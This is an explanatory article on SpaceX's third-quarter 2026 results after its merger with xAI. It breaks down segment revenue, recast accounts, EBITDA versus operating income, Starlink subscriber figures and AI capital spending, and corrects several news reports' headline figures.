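# SpaceX's third-quarter 2026 results: revenue more than doubled while AI spending nearly tripled

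## SpaceX after the xAI merger, and how to read its accounts

SpaceX (Space Exploration Technologies Corp.) is an American company that builds and launches rockets and sells satellite internet access under the name Starlink. It has also run an artificial intelligence business since February 2026. Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 and is its chief executive. On 20 October 2026, SpaceX published its results for the third quarter, July to September. Revenue was $14.58 billion, 161% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by the American broadcaster KSL. Net income was $4.4 billion, compared with a loss of $1.1 billion a year earlier. The company spent $19.6 billion in the quarter on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and satellites, including $16.4 billion on AI.

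Reuters' German service reported in its headline that revenue had doubled and AI spending had tripled. In the text, its reporters wrote that revenue had "more than doubled" and spending on new data centres had "nearly tripled", so the headline understates the growth in revenue and overstates the growth in spending. To judge either claim, readers need to know which businesses the figures cover and what accountants count as revenue, spending and profit.

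### SpaceX and xAI before 2026

SpaceX made its name by lowering the price of reaching orbit. Its small Falcon 1 rocket first reached orbit in 2008, and the larger Falcon 9 followed in 2010. In December 2015 the company landed a Falcon 9 booster, the stage that supplies the thrust at lift-off, so that it could fly again. SpaceX says in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit in every year since 2023. An American company must file this kind of document before it sells shares to the public.

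Much of that mass is SpaceX's own. Of its 165 Falcon launches in 2025, 122 carried satellites for Starlink, which has sold broadband since 2020 and had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. By then Starlink also supplied the profits, while the rocket business was losing money because SpaceX was spending $3 billion a year on research for Starship, a much larger rocket that it wants to make fully reusable.

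Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development (Buntz, 2026, *The 12-year quest behind the SpaceX-xAI merger*). Its main product is Grok, a family of large language models (AI systems that generate text), which it sells by subscription and to businesses. To train Grok, xAI built a data centre called Colossus inside a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and then a larger one, Colossus II, on sites in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. The first chips at Colossus went into service after 122 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a data centre on an empty site. The comparison is somewhat favourable to Colossus because the factory building already existed. In March 2025 xAI also took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which brought advertising revenue, many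 users and a stream of new posts for Grok to draw on.

### The merger of February 2026

SpaceX announced its takeover of xAI on 2 February 2026, and the merger took effect the same day. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Buntz notes that this was more than double the $500 billion valuation that had made OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the world's most valuable start-up four months earlier. Neither SpaceX nor xAI had publicly traded shares, so the valuation was not based on a stock market price.

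The official reason for the deal was to put data centres in space. Musk argued that electricity limits the growth of AI, that a solar panel in orbit yields roughly five times as much power as one on the ground, and that space would become the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it expects to begin deploying data-centre satellites "as early as 2028". Buntz suggests a financial reason: xAI was spending far more than it earned, and joining SpaceX gave it a route to the largest share sale in history. Both explanations may well be true.

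Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when they merged. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Musk owns about 92% of Class B. On the terms planned for the June share sale, he would hold about 82.4% of all votes, enough to elect the entire board. He also had a personal award tied to xAI's value, which xAI had granted in November 2025. At the merger, SpaceX converted it into a right to SpaceX shares equal to 0.2% of the company's capital for each of twelve valuation milestones. In March 2026, SpaceX replaced the award with 302 million restricted Class B shares. These vest only if the company reaches set market values and also completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year.

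A company that buys a business from an unrelated owner counts its revenue only from the day of purchase. But because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, SpaceX recast its past accounts as though xAI and X had always belonged to it. The growth rates published in October therefore use a third quarter of 2025 that already includes $813 million of AI revenue from months in which SpaceX did not own xAI, so the merger itself adds nothing to the 161%. By contrast, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has contributed revenue only since SpaceX completed its purchase on 14 August 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion, according to Expansión's *La “Superinteligencia” ya es el negocio más grande de SpaceX* (2026).

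The recasting also changed the reported results for 2025. Rockets and Starlink together earned $3.8 billion from operations that year, on revenue of $15.5 billion. With xAI and X included, revenue was $18.7 billion and the operating loss was $2.6 billion.

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, in what the exchange called the largest initial public offering in history, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. Bloomberg's *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* reports that investors paid $135 a share. SpaceX had expected to raise about $74 billion at that price after costs.

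### The three segments

SpaceX reports its business in three parts, called segments. The Space segment launches satellites, cargo and astronauts for customers and develops Starship. It records revenue from an ordinary satellite launch only when the rocket flies, even if the customer paid earlier. Launches of Starlink satellites bring the segment no outside revenue. SpaceX counts the launch cost as part of the satellites' cost and charges it to the Connectivity segment over several years.

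Connectivity consists of Starlink and related services: broadband for households, companies and governments, and a newer service that links ordinary mobile phones to satellites.

The remaining segment holds the data centres, Grok, X and, since August, Cursor. SpaceX called it the AI segment until the second-quarter results and now calls it Super Intelligence. Expansión reports that SpaceX adopted the name after President Donald Trump asked for a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". Only the label changed, so older figures for "AI" and newer ones for "Super Intelligence" belong to the same series. The new name does not imply that Grok surpasses human intelligence. Neither name fits the segment very well, because it also includes X's advertising and subscriptions. SpaceX counts the X subscriptions under "AI solutions and infrastructure", along with Grok subscriptions and the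 rental of computing power.

In its prospectus SpaceX gives four measures for each segment, and for 2025 they point in different directions.

| 2025, $ billion | Revenue | Operating income | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| AI (now Super Intelligence) | 3.2 | −6.4 | −1.2 | 12.7 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 20.7 |

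On these figures, the rocket business either lost $0.7 billion or made $0.7 billion, and SpaceX as a whole either lost $2.6 billion or made $6.6 billion. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things, as a single purchase can illustrate.

### One $100 chip in the accounts

Suppose a firm buys an AI chip for $100 in cash on the first day of the year. It rents the chip to a customer for $40 a year and pays $10 a year for electricity and staff. It expects the chip to last five years and then be worth nothing.

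Revenue is what the firm earns from customers, here $40 a year. The $100 is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on an asset that will be used for several years. Accountants spread this cost over the life of the chip, deducting $20 a year from profit for five years, and call the yearly charge depreciation. Operating income is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including depreciation, so it is 40 − 10 − 20 = $10. EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) leaves out the $20 of depreciation, so it is $30. Amortisation is depreciation for intangible assets such as patents. Free cash flow is the cash that operations bring in, minus capex.

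| $ | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Operating income | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Capital expenditure | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Free cash flow | −70 | 30 | 50 |

Over the chip's life, operating income and free cash flow both add up to $50 and differ only in timing. Adjusted EBITDA adds up to $150 because it never subtracts the chip's price.

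Because of timing, a growing firm can report rising profits while using more cash each year. Suppose it buys one chip in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Its operating income rises from $10 to $30 to $70, while its free cash flow falls from −$70 to −$110 to −$190. The negative cash flow alone does not show whether the chips are a good investment.

That depends on how long customers keep paying. If a better chip makes this one worthless after three years, the firm will have spent $100 and collected $90 after running costs. Its accounts will have shown an operating profit of $10 in each of those years, but it must then write off the remaining $40 at once, a charge known as an impairment, which leaves a loss of $10 over the three years. Every operating profit in the AI business therefore depends on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful.

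Even then, adjusted EBITDA would not reflect the mishap. "Adjusted" means that a company also leaves out other items of its own choosing, so the definition varies between companies. SpaceX's *Information Leaflet* (2026) for British investors starts from operating income and adds back depreciation and amortisation, share-based compensation (pay in the form of shares), impairments and restructuring charges. For Connectivity in 2025, adding $2.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation and $0.4 billion of share-based compensation to $4.4 billion of operating income gave $7.2 billion. The measure helps show whether a business covers its running costs, but it is a poor guide when the main cost is equipment that wears out or goes out of date.

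In the second quarter of 2026, new cloud-computing contracts lifted the AI segment into positive adjusted EBITDA for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the same segment and quarter. SpaceX's release for that quarter (2026) confirms both, putting the segment's adjusted EBITDA at $1.15 billion and its operating loss at $1.26 billion. The $2.4 billion difference consists of the items SpaceX adds back to calculate adjusted EBITDA. Capex was far larger than either figure, at $15.8 billion.

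ABC News also blamed the loss in part on AI spending that had more than doubled from the previous quarter. If that spending is capex, which did double, it doesn't explain the loss, because the cost of a chip reduces operating income only gradually, through depreciation. The AI segment's operating loss halved in the same quarter that its capex doubled.

Buntz cites an older, much-repeated Bloomberg projection that xAI would lose $13 billion in 2025 on revenue of roughly $500 million. Musk has called the related claim that xAI was burning about $1 billion a month "nonsense". The prospectus shows an operating loss of $6.4 billion for the AI segment that year, about half of Bloomberg's number. But subtracting the segment's capex of $12.7 billion from its adjusted EBITDA of −$1.2 billion gives an outflow of nearly $14 billion. The comparison is rough, since the segment includes X and adjusted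 EBITDA only approximates cash from operations. Still, it suggests that the $13 billion was a cash outflow, mostly for equipment, that was wrongly called a loss.

Net income, which most headlines call profit, is what remains after interest, investment gains and losses, and tax. If the firm in the example had borrowed its $100 at 8%, operating income would still be $10, but only $2 would remain before tax. In SpaceX's third quarter, by contrast, net income of $4.4 billion exceeded operating income of $2.8 billion, so at least $1.6 billion of the profit came from sources other than running the business. Adjusted EBITDA for the same quarter was $8.8 billion, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*.

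Growth rates also depend on the period used for comparison. "Year on year" compares a quarter with the same quarter one year earlier, and "quarter on quarter" compares it with the quarter immediately before. For example, the Super Intelligence segment had operating income of $431 million in the third quarter. Bloomberg compares this with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, while ABC News compares it with a loss of $1.26 billion in the previous quarter, so the improvement is larger in Bloomberg's comparison.

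A run rate is the revenue of one month or quarter scaled up to a full year. CNA's *SpaceX revenue jumps in debut results as satellite, AI businesses surge* reported that SpaceX's managers used one for their main forecast in August. If the firm in the example rents out one chip until the end of September and ten from 1 October, its last quarter brings in $100. That gives a run rate of $400, although its revenue for the whole year is only $130. Backlog is revenue under signed contracts that the company has not yet earned. A customer who signs for the full five years of one chip adds $200 to backlog that day but nothing to revenue. How much of the $200 the firm eventually receives depends on the customer's right to cancel.

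## What the doubling of revenue consists of

SpaceX's third-quarter revenue rose by a factor of 2.6, from $5.576 billion in 2025 to $14.575 billion in 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026). About three quarters of the $9.0 billion increase came from the Super Intelligence segment, and nearly all the rest came from Connectivity, the Starlink business.

| $ million | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Increase | Growth | Share of total increase |
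|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence | 813 | 7,560 | 6,747 | 830% | 75% |
| Connectivity | 3,098 | 5,248 | 2,150 | 69% | 24% |
| Space | 1,665 | 1,767 | 102 | 6% | 1% |
| Whole company | 5,576 | 14,575 | 8,999 | 161% | 100% |

El Español's *SpaceX bate previsiones con un beneficio de 3.926 millones* (2026) gives the 2026 segment figures and a more exact growth rate of 69.4% for Connectivity. The year-earlier figures for Connectivity and Space are calculated from that rate and the company total, so they may be off by a million dollars or two.

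Without Super Intelligence, SpaceX's revenue would have grown 47%, from $4.76 billion to $7.02 billion. That is fast for a company of this size, but well short of doubling. Super Intelligence's share of revenue rose from 15% to 52% within a year, while Connectivity's fell from 56% to 36%, even though Connectivity's sales rose by more than two thirds. The British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown (2026) now describes SpaceX as an AI infrastructure business "with a space business attached".

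AI revenue grew 830%, which means it reached 9.3 times the original amount, since growth of 100% is a doubling. CNA correctly reported that it rose more than ninefold, while El Español wrote that it was almost nine times higher and Fakti.bg that it was almost ten times more.

Almost all of the segment's increase, $6.7 billion, came from what SpaceX calls solutions and infrastructure, according to Gulf News, and almost none came from advertising on X. Most of the segment's revenue now comes from renting out computing power, with smaller amounts from Cursor and from subscriptions to Grok and X.

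### The merger and the year-earlier figure

The merger with xAI produced none of this growth, because SpaceX recast its 2025 revenue to include that of xAI and X. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it did so because the deals were "between entities under common control".

Moving a business between two companies with the same controlling owner brings nothing into the group from outside, so counting the transfer as growth would let the owner inflate one company's figures. If SpaceX had counted xAI only from February 2026, its revenue for the third quarter of 2025 would have been $4.76 billion, and it could have reported growth of 206% instead of 161%.

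The recast accounts also show how small the AI business was. *Financial Review* (2026), a summary of SpaceX's disclosed figures, reports that the segment's revenue fell from $2.96 billion in 2023 to $2.62 billion in 2024, then rose to $3.20 billion in 2025, 8% above its 2023 level. Most of it came from advertising on X, which brought in $2.32 billion in 2023 and $1.84 billion in 2025. Advertising still made up 56% of the segment's revenue in the second half of 2025. The 830% therefore compares a quarter in which the segment's revenue came mostly from renting out computers with a period in which it came mostly from a social network.

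The merger still matters to the growth rate, because SpaceX without xAI would have reported only 47% growth. We can't tell from revenue figures whether xAI could have built its data centres as quickly on its own.

### What Cursor added

Unlike xAI, Cursor added to revenue growth through acquisition, because SpaceX counts its revenue only from 14 August 2026 and the year-earlier figure includes none of it.

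In April, SpaceX disclosed an option to buy Cursor, and in June, days after its IPO, it announced the takeover. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026) describes the deal as a way to catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models were ahead of Grok, especially at writing code, a field in which Cursor was among the fastest-growing firms. The two companies were already working together. They trained Grok 4.5, which SpaceX released in July, according to SpaceX's second-quarter release (2026).

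SpaceX paid the agreed $60 billion in its own Class A shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before completion. The purchase price therefore required no cash and is not part of the $19.6 billion in capital expenditure.

Cursor added $608 million to third-quarter revenue, about 7% of SpaceX's $9.0 billion increase. Without Cursor, SpaceX's revenue would have been $13.97 billion, and it would have grown 150% instead of 161%. The Super Intelligence segment's revenue would have grown 755% instead of 830%.

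The $608 million covers only 48 days, which is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. In June, The Next Web put Cursor's annualised revenue from business customers at around $2.6 billion. The two figures may not cover the same customers, but Cursor was probably still growing quickly when SpaceX bought it.

The short period will also affect fourth-quarter results, which will include all 92 days of Cursor's revenue. Even if Cursor's daily sales do not rise, that will add about $560 million to SpaceX's revenue compared with the third quarter. Measuring how fast the rest of the company is growing requires subtracting that amount.

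### A year earlier or a quarter earlier

The third quarter looks different when compared with the second. The table shows SpaceX's revenue for seven quarters, with xAI and X included throughout. Some 2025 figures come from subtracting published quarters from half-year and full-year totals.

| $ million | Space | Connectivity | Super Intelligence | Whole company | Year on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
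| Q1 2025 | 865 | 2,474 | 728 | 4,067 | |
| Q2 2025 | 746 | 2,588 | 737 | 4,071 | |
| Q3 2025 | 1,665 | 3,098 | 813 | 5,576 | |
| Q4 2025 | 810 | 3,227 | 923 | 4,960 | |
| Q1 2026 | 619 | 3,257 | 818 | 4,694 | 15% |
| Q2 2026 | 962 | 4,291 | 2,561 | 7,814 | 92% |
| Q3 2026 | 1,767 | 5,248 | 7,560 | 14,575 | 161% |

All of the 161% growth in SpaceX's revenue over the year came in the last six months, when revenue tripled. Revenue had fallen in the two quarters before that, and at the start of 2026 it was only 15% higher than a year earlier. The third quarter of 2025, the base for the comparison, was the strongest of that year, so the high growth rate is not the result of a weak base.

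Revenue rose 87% from the second quarter. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Rises After Hours On AI-Driven Revenue Surge* reports a 161% increase from a year earlier.

Other reports mix quarterly and yearly comparisons without much warning. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports in its headline that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, which is the increase from $2.56 billion in the second quarter. But the article opens with the company's growth over a year and gives Starlink's 69% growth over the same period. A reader who takes "nearly tripled" as another yearly figure will think that AI revenue grew by less than 200% from the third quarter of 2025, but it grew by 830%.

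The Space segment's growth differs most between the two comparisons. Its revenue rose 6% year on year but 84% quarter on quarter, and it supplied 1% of the company's year-on-year growth and 12% of its quarter-on-quarter growth. Launch revenue varies widely from quarter to quarter because SpaceX records most of it on the day a rocket flies and some customers pay far more than others. SpaceX flew 12 launches for customers in the third quarter and ten in the second, so the number of flights explains only a small part of the quarterly increase. Payments for development work and the mix of customers probably explain more.

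The segment's third quarter of 2025 also brought in about twice as much as the quarters before and after it, so the 6% figure compares two unusually good quarters. Space revenue over the first nine months rose 2%, from $3.28 billion to $3.35 billion, which is a better guide to how the rocket business is doing than either quarterly figure.

The new Starship rocket contributed little or nothing to the revenue growth. It carried 26 Starlink satellites into orbit, but they belonged to SpaceX, and the Space segment earns no outside revenue from launching them. Fakti.bg calls the flight Starship's first revenue-generating mission, but it can bring in money only later, from the customers the satellites serve.

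### The August results

Much of the August coverage closely resembles October's. On 4 August 2026 SpaceX published its second-quarter results, its first as a listed company. Revenue was $7.8 billion, 92% more than a year earlier. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) and the Polish broker XTB (2026) both said revenue had nearly doubled. In both quarters sales beat forecasts and AI spending was very high.

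Second-quarter growth was split more evenly between AI and Connectivity (Starlink), however. Of the $3.74 billion in revenue that SpaceX added year on year, 49% came from AI, 46% from Connectivity and 6% from Space. Connectivity was still the largest segment. In the third quarter, AI contributed three times as much to growth as Connectivity and overtook it in total revenue.

The change began in the second quarter with new contracts for computing power, and it continued in the third. The segment's second-quarter revenue rose $1.8 billion from a year earlier, and SpaceX attributes $1.6 billion of that increase to the new contracts.

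Revenue also nearly doubled over the first nine months of 2026, rising 97.5% to $27.08 billion, according to El Español. "Nearly doubled" can therefore describe the second quarter against the year before, the third quarter against the second, or the first nine months against the same months of 2025. The dollar amount is the safest way to tell which is meant. An article that gives SpaceX's latest revenue as $7.8 billion, or mentions a quarterly loss of $541 million, is about the August results.

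XTB's August article describes AI revenue as nearly tripling year on year, but its list of key figures gives growth of 247%, which means revenue rose to about 3.5 times the earlier amount.

### Starlink's customers and what they pay

Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, up 89% from 7.2 million a year before. Average monthly revenue per user fell 17%, from $83 to $69, so the number of subscribers grew faster than the revenue from them.

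In the third quarter of 2025, about 6.6 million subscribers paid an average of $83 a month. A year later, about 12.8 million paid an average of $69 a month. These subscriber figures are averages of the numbers at the start and end of each quarter. On this rough calculation, quarterly subscription revenue rose about 60%, from $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion. At the old average price, the 12.8 million subscribers would have paid about $540 million more in the quarter, but many of them would presumably not have signed up.

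The average amount Starlink customers pay can fall without existing customers paying less. If everyone who subscribed a year ago still paid $83 on average, the 6.4 million customers added since would bring the overall average down to $69 by paying about $53 each. CNA puts the average at $99 in 2023 and attributes the decline to cheaper plans and expansion abroad. *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026) reports that Starlink now covers 174 countries or markets. SpaceX has warned that growth beyond the wealthiest countries could lower the average further.

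Average revenue per user rose from $66 to $69 in the latest quarter, after two quarters without change. Hargreaves Lansdown attributes the rise to higher prices. The figure is still lower than a year earlier, so reports that revenue per user is falling and reports that it is rising are both correct. One quarter's rise is not enough to show that the long decline has ended.

Companies and governments contributed more than half of Connectivity's revenue growth in the second quarter. Revenue from these customers rose by $939 million year on year, while consumer revenue rose by $764 million, according to SpaceX's release for that quarter. In the third quarter, revenue from companies and governments grew 91%, Keith reports, again faster than the segment as a whole. These customers include government agencies and airlines, which buy internet access for their passengers. More than 3,800 aircraft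 now carry Starlink equipment. SpaceX expects companies and governments to eventually bring in more revenue than households.

### Whether Starlink beat the forecasts

News reports disagree on whether Starlink's 13.6 million subscribers beat analysts' forecasts. Reuters, in a story CNA carried on 20 October, reported that Starlink had easily beaten a forecast of 12.19 million. Bloomberg reported the same evening that it had fallen short of a forecast of 14.2 million.

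Bloomberg is right, and the 12.19 million is almost certainly the forecast for the previous quarter. In August, XTB compared Starlink's 12 million subscribers at the end of June with expectations of 12.19 million. Asianet Newsable's *Starlink Gains Financial Momentum Despite Slowing Subscriber Growth* summarises a report by the investment research firm Bernstein, which gives 12 million subscribers against 12.2 million expected in the second quarter, and 13.6 million against 14.2 million expected in the third.

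The Reuters figure of 12.19 million subscribers is also implausible as a forecast for the end of September. Starlink already had 12 million in June, after adding 1.7 million in the previous three months, so analysts would have had to expect growth to nearly stop.

Gerut cites a forecast of 2.29 million new subscribers for the quarter, which would have brought the total to about 14.3 million. Starlink added 1.6 million, 30% fewer than forecast, and ended the quarter with 13.6 million, about 4% fewer. The 30% shortfall is the better measure of the quarter, because most of the 13.6 million had signed up before it began.

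Connectivity revenue was $5.25 billion, above the forecast of $4.92 billion, even though there were fewer subscribers than expected. Higher revenue per user and strong sales to companies and governments can explain this. Revenue also exceeded forecasts in the other segments, by $1.09 billion in Super Intelligence and $0.31 billion in Space.

Bernstein sees signs that Starlink's subscriber growth is slowing, because the quarterly rate fell from 17% to 13%. Part of that decline reflects a larger subscriber base, since Starlink added nearly as many customers in the third quarter (1.6 million) as in the second (1.7 million). But analysts had been counting on growth to speed up.

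## What the tripling of AI spending refers to

The near-tripling refers to SpaceX's total capital expenditure, which includes rockets and satellites as well as AI. It rose by a factor of 2.85, from $6.88 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $19.59 billion a year later, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit After a Year-Earlier Loss* (2026). Reuters' English report, carried by KSL, said that capital expenses had nearly tripled and gave the AI share separately. Reuters' German service described the same growth as spending on AI and its data centres.

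SpaceX's AI segment, Super Intelligence, spent $16.44 billion in the quarter, 84% of the total. The Space segment spent $1.61 billion and Connectivity $1.54 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Jumps On Blowout Quarter As AI Sends Revenue, EBITDA Soaring* (2026). Outside AI, SpaceX spends mainly on Starship and its launch sites, and on Starlink satellites and ground stations.

Neither Reuters nor Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* gives AI capex for the third quarter of 2025, so its growth can only be estimated. SpaceX's total capex that quarter was $6.88 billion, so AI capex has since grown by a factor of at least 2.4. Space and Connectivity together spent $8.0 billion over the whole of 2025, an average of $2.0 billion a quarter. If they spent that much in the third quarter, $4.9 billion was left for AI, and AI capex has grown by a factor of 3.4. It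 grew less than threefold only if Space and Connectivity spent less than $1.4 billion that quarter, 30% below their average for the year.

AI capex therefore probably more than tripled. The German headline may be more accurate than the sentence beneath it, although both are based on a figure from a different line of the accounts.

### When the spending rose

SpaceX's AI capex was $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, according to *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (Phillips, 2026). These figures are from the recast accounts, so none of the increase comes from the merger. In the first nine months of 2026, the AI segment spent $40.0 billion, more than twice as much as in the previous three years combined.

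| $ billion | Super Intelligence | Space and Connectivity | Whole company | Super Intelligence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 12.73 | 8.01 | 20.74 | 61% |
| Q1 2026 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 76% |
| Q2 2026 | 15.83 | 2.54 | 18.37 | 86% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.44 | 3.15 | 19.59 | 84% |

AI capex doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose only 4% in the third. Total capex rose 7%, or $1.2 billion, in the third quarter, and half of that increase came from rockets and satellites. The venture capitalist Tunguz puts second-quarter capex at $1.17 billion for Space and $1.37 billion for Connectivity, so Space capex grew 38% in the third quarter, the fastest of the three segments.

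SpaceX's second-quarter capex, reported in August, surprised analysts. They had expected about $13 billion, and the actual figure of $18.37 billion moved the share price, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Third-quarter capex, reported in October, was $19.6 billion, as analysts had expected.

SpaceX's capex was higher in the third quarter than in the second, although its year-over-year growth was slower. Second-quarter capex was 6.5 times the $2.83 billion of a year earlier, while third-quarter capex was 2.85 times the $6.88 billion of a year earlier. The growth rate fell from "more than six times" in August's report to "nearly tripled" in October's because the year-earlier base was larger, as xAI's building programme had picked up speed in the summer of 2025.

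### Capex and the other costs of AI

"AI spending" can also mean the cost of running the business. Subtracting the Super Intelligence segment's operating income from its revenue gives costs of $7.13 billion. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), that was $4.6 billion more than a year earlier, so costs then were about $2.5 billion. By coincidence, the segment's running costs also nearly tripled, by a factor of 2.8, but they were less than half of its capex.

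These costs include staff, electricity, research, Cursor's expenses since August and depreciation on chips that SpaceX bought earlier. Adding them to capex to get a total for AI would count the same chips twice.

Research and capex are especially easy to confuse. SpaceX spent $4.60 billion on research and development in the third quarter, Freedom Bunker reports, but that covers the whole company, including Starship. Much AI research involves running thousands of chips for weeks to train a model, so depreciation and electricity account for much of the cost. On the August earnings call, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said the AI segment's costs had risen by $1.6 billion in a year because of research, and mainly the infrastructure behind it (SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX therefore records the purchase of a chip to train Grok as capex, then records the chip's depreciation as a research expense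 over the following years.

Accountants usually count the pay of people who build a data centre as capex and the pay of people who operate it as a running cost. In early October SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments at its Memphis and Southaven sites, according to a Business Insider report summarised in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Applicants with construction experience had an advantage, so some of that money will probably count as capex.

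Capex also leaves out some of the equipment SpaceX acquires. In the first half of 2026, SpaceX acquired $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and other financing that isn't counted as capex, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Capex in those six months was $28.5 billion, so including this equipment would raise the total by about 14%. The amount SpaceX owed suppliers also grew by $5.0 billion in the third quarter. If part of this is for chips it has received but not yet paid for, they will be counted in a later quarter's capex.

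### What the money bought

Most of the money went into the Memphis and Southaven sites, where SpaceX is still building Colossus II. The company measures its progress in gigawatts of what it calls nameplate compute. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of September 2025, 1.0 in March 2026, 1.4 in June and 1.7 at the end of September 2026. Analysts had expected 1.74 by then.

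SpaceX calculates this figure by multiplying the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) installed at the end of the quarter by the power each one draws. The figure leaves out cooling, electrical losses and the building's other needs, as Cape Fear Advisors found in the company's second-quarter filing. The sites therefore need more than 1.7 gigawatts of electricity when every chip is running.

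Cape Fear Advisors estimates that a current Nvidia processor draws 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 1.7 gigawatts would power 850,000 to 1.2 million processors. The real number is probably higher, because Colossus opened with older chips that each use less power.

Nameplate compute measures the size of SpaceX's computing capacity. It doesn't show how many of the chips are busy, who is using them or how much work they do. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing power probably grew by more than capacity, which nearly tripled in a year. The measure is SpaceX's own and isn't part of the audited accounts. It works well for comparing one SpaceX quarter with another, but less well for comparing SpaceX with a rival that includes cooling in its total.

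The chips come from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors. Musk said in August that SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia from then on, because he considers its next generation, Vera Rubin, the best available. On the October call, SpaceX's managers said that roughly 200,000 of the current GB300 processors were coming online every month. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that this adds 0.28 to 0.44 gigawatts a month, about as much as SpaceX added in the whole third quarter. One published transcript gives the figure as 20,000 a month in a later answer, but that would be too few to produce the growth SpaceX announced for October.

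All of this capacity is on the ground, as the data centres in space that Musk promised do not exist yet. SpaceX has brought forward the launch of its first AI satellites from 2028 to 2027, according to Dagens PS's *Musks högra hand ville hålla igen*, a Swedish article that draws on a Fortune profile of the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell.

### What a gigawatt costs

The capacity SpaceX adds in a quarter is not proportional to its AI spending in that quarter. It spent $15.8 billion on AI and added 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, then spent slightly more and added 0.3 gigawatts in the third. That is about $40 billion per gigawatt in the second quarter and $55 billion in the third, though building costs surely did not rise by more than a third in three months. Rounding explains some of the difference, because an increase of 0.3 between two rounded figures could be anything from 0.2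 to 0.4.

Timing probably accounts for more, because a chip counts towards capacity only once SpaceX has installed it, whereas SpaceX pays for land, buildings and power equipment months earlier. The company does this deliberately. Musk said in August that he wanted far more power and cooling than chips, which makes sense because the chips are the expensive part and earn nothing without electricity. His tentative target was 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but he expected to reach closer to 15.

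Hargreaves Lansdown estimates the full cost of a gigawatt at around $30 billion to $50 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates a ceiling of $34.5 billion for SpaceX by dividing all $58.8 billion of its AI capex since the start of 2023 by the 1.7 gigawatts in place. This overstates the cost of what is running, since some of the money went into unfinished sites, but it leaves out equipment that SpaceX leases.

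According to Dagens PS, Andrew McCalip, head of research at the space manufacturer Varda Space Industries, has calculated that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $51.1 billion over five years, a little more than three times as much as on the ground. That implies about $16 billion for a gigawatt on Earth, half of what SpaceX seems to be paying. McCalip most likely compared only buildings, power and launches and left out the chips, which cost about the same in either place. If so, his numbers are useful for comparing orbit with the ground but not for judging SpaceX's capex.

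If Hargreaves Lansdown's range is right, the 0.3 gigawatts that SpaceX added in the third quarter cost between $9 billion and $15 billion. The rest of the $16.4 billion, roughly $1 billion to $7 billion, paid for capacity that will come into service later.

### Spending in the fourth quarter

Reports disagree about SpaceX's capex after the third quarter. Reuters' English report states that SpaceX expects spending to stay near the third-quarter level in the near future. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026) reports a plan to roughly double that level in the fourth quarter, and The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* attributes the $35 billion to $40 billion range to Johnsen.

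The contradiction arose because Reuters updated its story but kept an older sentence. That sentence already appears in CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, an early version written before Musk spoke on the call with investors. Johnsen gave the new range on that call, and Reuters then added a quotation from Musk without changing the sentence. It most likely reflects guidance from August, when Johnsen told analysts to expect capex in the next two quarters "very similar" to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. That guidance held for the third quarter, when capex was 7% higher, but SpaceX now plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth.

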